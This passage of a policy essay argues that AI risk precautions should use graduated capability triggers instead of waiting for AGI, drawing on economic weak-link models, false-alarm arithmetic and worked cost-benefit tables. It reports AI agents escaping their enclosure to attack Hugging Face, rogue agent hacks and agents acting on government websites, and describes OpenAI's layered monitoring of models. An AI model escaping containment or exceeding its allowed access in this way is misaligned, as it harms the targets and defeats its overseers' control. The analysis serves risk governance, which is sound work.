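Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will improve itself without limit, but they admit they could be wrong, so they want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture this danger, because AI could meet one while still far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting one. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is an early warning system of roughly this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Toner on the design of triggers, even though they expect much slower change.

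### When one missing ability blocks everything

A better defense of waiting comes from economics. Most valuable work consists of many tasks, and doing one extremely well helps little if another holds up the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that we each have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but we are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls the steps that limit the rest "weak links".

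Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model of the American economy on this idea. They calculate that, on a given task, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation therefore raises growth by moving tasks from workers to machines, whose productivity grows faster. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports that automation accounts for about half of past growth. But the tasks people still do limit how much the economy gains from the automated ones.

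A simple formula shows how strong this limit can be. Let *s*ᵢ be the share of spending that goes to task *i* at the start, and let *a*ᵢ be the factor by which its productivity rises. If tasks are poor substitutes for each other, one common form of the model gives

growth in output = 1 / (*s*₁/*a*₁ + *s*₂/*a*₂ + … + *s*ₙ/*a*ₙ)

This is a weighted harmonic mean. Suppose AI makes 2% of the economy infinitely productive and leaves the rest alone. Output is multiplied by 1/0.98, a rise of about 2%. If AI does the same for half the economy, output doubles, and a tenfold increase requires 90%. Something close to an "all" rule therefore fairly describes what AI has to achieve for the largest economic gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from Jones's argument.

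Economists do not all agree that bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth. The 2026 paper *Bridging Distant Ideas* reviews work on the question, including a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough.

Mollick gives a small example in *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of the medical evidence on a question. The model screened more than 146,000 citations and finished in two days what would have taken people about twelve work-years, with better accuracy than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. Although these gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, they meant the process still needed a person.

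The same reasoning can apply to harm. If a dangerous project has ten steps and AI fails at one of them, AI alone cannot complete it. A low minimum ability may then mean a low risk, and people can reasonably wait for AI's worst abilities to improve before worrying about that project.

The best reply is Jones's argument that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". An economy needs every link in a chain to hold, so an attacker has to break only one. Jones's example is an AI that is superhuman at programming, which a criminal could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The AI could do this harm even if it lacked other skills.

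People can also do the steps that an AI cannot. A human expert could email the scientists in Mollick's example, and a criminal can make a phone call or pick up a package. The weak-link argument is therefore much more reassuring about AI acting alone than about people misusing it.

Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps and show that a company may give AI a step that people do better if AI already does the steps before and after it. For example, suppose a step costs $4 when a person does it and $6 when AI does, but passing the work to the person and back costs another $3. The company saves $1 by letting AI do the whole sequence. This only works if AI can do the step to an acceptable standard.

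Finally, a weakness may disappear suddenly. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for the one problem that holds back a whole technical system. AI companies work hard on such a problem because everyone can see it, and once they solve it, the whole system improves suddenly. Mollick's example is slide decks, which models could already write well but had to build out of computer code until Google's image generator became good enough to draw each slide. If a dangerous project has a similar bottleneck, a trigger that is met only when AI gains its last missing ability leaves no time to prepare.

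### The cost of false alarms

Early triggers will sometimes lead people to act against a danger that doesn't exist. This is especially likely if a rule covers several abilities and any one of them is enough to trigger action. Suppose a test for one dangerous ability wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. If a rule uses five such tests and they are independent, about 41% of harmless models (1 − 0.9⁵) will be flagged by at least one.

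Dangerous abilities may also be rare among tested models. Suppose that 10 out of 200 models have a dangerous ability, and that a test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will raise 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones. If developers acted only when two independent, equally accurate tests both flagged a model, there would be about 8 correct alarms and 2 false ones. But they would also miss about 2 dangerous models instead of 1, which may be worse overall if the danger is severe.

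Precautions can be expensive and disruptive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring the company added after the break-in uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work being monitored. The company also had to stop many internal projects until it could move them to better-protected systems. These apparently included some safety research, since safety work was first in the queue to resume. A company that repeatedly took such precautions for no reason would waste a lot of money, and its staff might start to ignore the alarms.

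These drawbacks are a reason to match the response to the strength of the evidence, which does less harm than waiting for certainty. In OpenAI's monitoring, for example, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts human staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Most false alarms should then use only a little computing power, and few should lead to a pause.

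### People who did not wait for AGI

In 2026, several developers and governments acted or proposed to act for reasons other than all-tasks definitions. They would have done little if those definitions had strongly influenced their decisions.

Immediately after the July break-in, OpenAI stopped running its leading models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 18 its largest planned training run was still on hold, partly because of preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

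Anthropic at first took a different position, saying in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By September 2 it too had paused some training after incidents with its agents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing what its agents had done on the government websites. According to Condon, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to need more pauses. It did not mention AGI as a condition for pausing or resuming.

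These pauses are good evidence that developers can act without an AGI trigger, but most of them followed an incident. Waiting until agents have broken into something also delays action. OpenAI's response to Astra's hacking ability is a better example, because the company began to act while it was still unsure whether the model had reached the threshold. All of the pauses were voluntary, and President Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

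European law uses a trigger that developers can calculate before training starts. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A common estimate of the number of operations is

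6 × (number of the model's parameters) × (number of tokens in its training data)

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model crosses the limit even if it plays Atari games badly. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A small model specialized for hacking could stay below the limit, and better algorithms let developers get more ability from the same number of operations. The limit works best as a simple way to choose which models to test more closely, with any further action depending on their specific abilities.

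Microsoft did not make its proposals depend on AGI either. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It proposes limits on AI research that tighten as the AI works more independently. It also recommends that legislators authorize governments in advance to impose further measures, beginning with demands for information and possibly ending with restrictions on computing power. For high-risk systems, it proposes an externally controlled "safety brake" that could pause or shut down unauthorized activity.

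Microsoft argues that society should have rules ready before a crisis, which would mean not waiting for a final test. But its summary does not specify how independent AI research would have to be before each limit applied, and no government has to adopt the plan. Without agreed measurements, a graduated scale can lead to the same arguments as a definition of AGI. Still, people can agree on the scale's first steps before settling the final one.

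### Which harms need which abilities

Whether an all-tasks trigger is too late depends mostly on how many abilities a harm requires.

| Abilities needed | Example | Suitable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One | A criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's computers | Any one dangerous ability |
| A few together | AI speeds up its own development faster than people can check it | A named combination |
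| Nearly all | AI replaces most of the staff in most offices | Most or all tasks |

AI can contribute to the first kind of harm even if it is poor at everything else. The break-in at Hugging Face probably belongs in the second row, because the agents had to escape their enclosure, find a target and carry out a multi-step attack without human direction. Cotra's self-sufficient AI population is an extreme case of the third.

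A harm can move up the table when people help, because the AI then needs fewer abilities. An AI that attacks a hospital on its own has to choose the target, get into its systems, avoid detection and collect a ransom. If it works with a gang, it may only have to find a way in. A developer who wants to know how many abilities an AI needs to cause a harm should therefore count only the ones that a likely accomplice lacks.

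Morris and colleagues' point about minimum levels of planning and memory matters most for the danger of an AI improving itself without people, since an AI that lacks those abilities may not be able to do so. But a trigger for that danger only has to include the abilities that AI research uses, so it can leave out others such as musical judgment and driving.

### A worked decision

A simple rule helps to decide when to start a precaution. Let *p* be the chance that the harm occurs this year without the precaution, *L* the loss that the precaution would avoid if it did, and *C* the yearly cost of the precaution. It is worth acting if

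*p* × *L* > *C*

*L* is usually smaller than the total loss. If an attack would cost $100 billion and the precaution would prevent half the damage, *L* is $50 billion.

Suppose AI has one dangerous ability during years one to three, a few that work together during years four to seven, and all the abilities on the list from year eight. Each of three harms has its own precaution, which costs $2 billion a year. The numbers are invented.

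| Harm | *L* | *p*, one ability | *p*, a few together | *p*, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on hospitals | $50 billion | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Runaway AI research | $100 billion | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| Sudden mass unemployment | $100 billion | 0.5% | 1.5% | 30% |

For attacks on hospitals, *p* × *L* is $5 billion in year one, well above the cost, so acting is worthwhile as soon as AI has one dangerous ability. For runaway research, *p* × *L* is $0.1 billion in the first three years and rises to $5 billion in year four. For unemployment, it stays below $2 billion until year eight, when it jumps to $30 billion.

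Subtracting the cost and adding up the first seven years gives the expected net benefit of each trigger, in billions of dollars:

| Harm | "Any" trigger | "A few together" trigger | "All" trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on hospitals | **41** | 32 | 0 |
| Runaway AI research | 6.3 | **12** | 0 |
| Sudden mass unemployment | −6.5 | −2 | **0** |

The "all" trigger scores zero in every case because it leads to no action in those seven years. It is the best choice for unemployment, where acting earlier wastes money, and by far the worst for attacks on hospitals. With these numbers, waiting too long costs up to $41 billion, while acting too early costs at most $6.5 billion. If the precaution against attacks cost $12 billion a year instead of $2 billion, even the "any" trigger would lose money.

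The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*, the chance of harm. A precaution that costs $2 billion a year and would avoid a loss of $10 trillion is worth taking if *p* is above 0.02%, but nobody can tell whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this year is 0.01% or 0.1%. For the very largest harms, the rule can therefore seldom show by itself whether a precaution is worth taking, and people will disagree about that for the same reasons that they disagree about AI in general.

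Precautions in the example also take effect the day people decide on them. If each one instead took two years to build and cost nothing until it was running, the "a few together" trigger would protect against runaway research only in years six and seven, and its net benefit would fall from $12 billion to $6 billion. The "any" trigger, which starts the work in year one, would have a net benefit of $10.1 billion and become the better choice.

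Even for unemployment, the "all" trigger is no longer the best one. If a government starts building its support scheme when AI has a few of the abilities, the scheme will be running two years before it is needed, at a net cost of $1 billion. If the government waits until AI has all of them, it will have no scheme in years eight and nine, when one would have been worth $28 billion a year.
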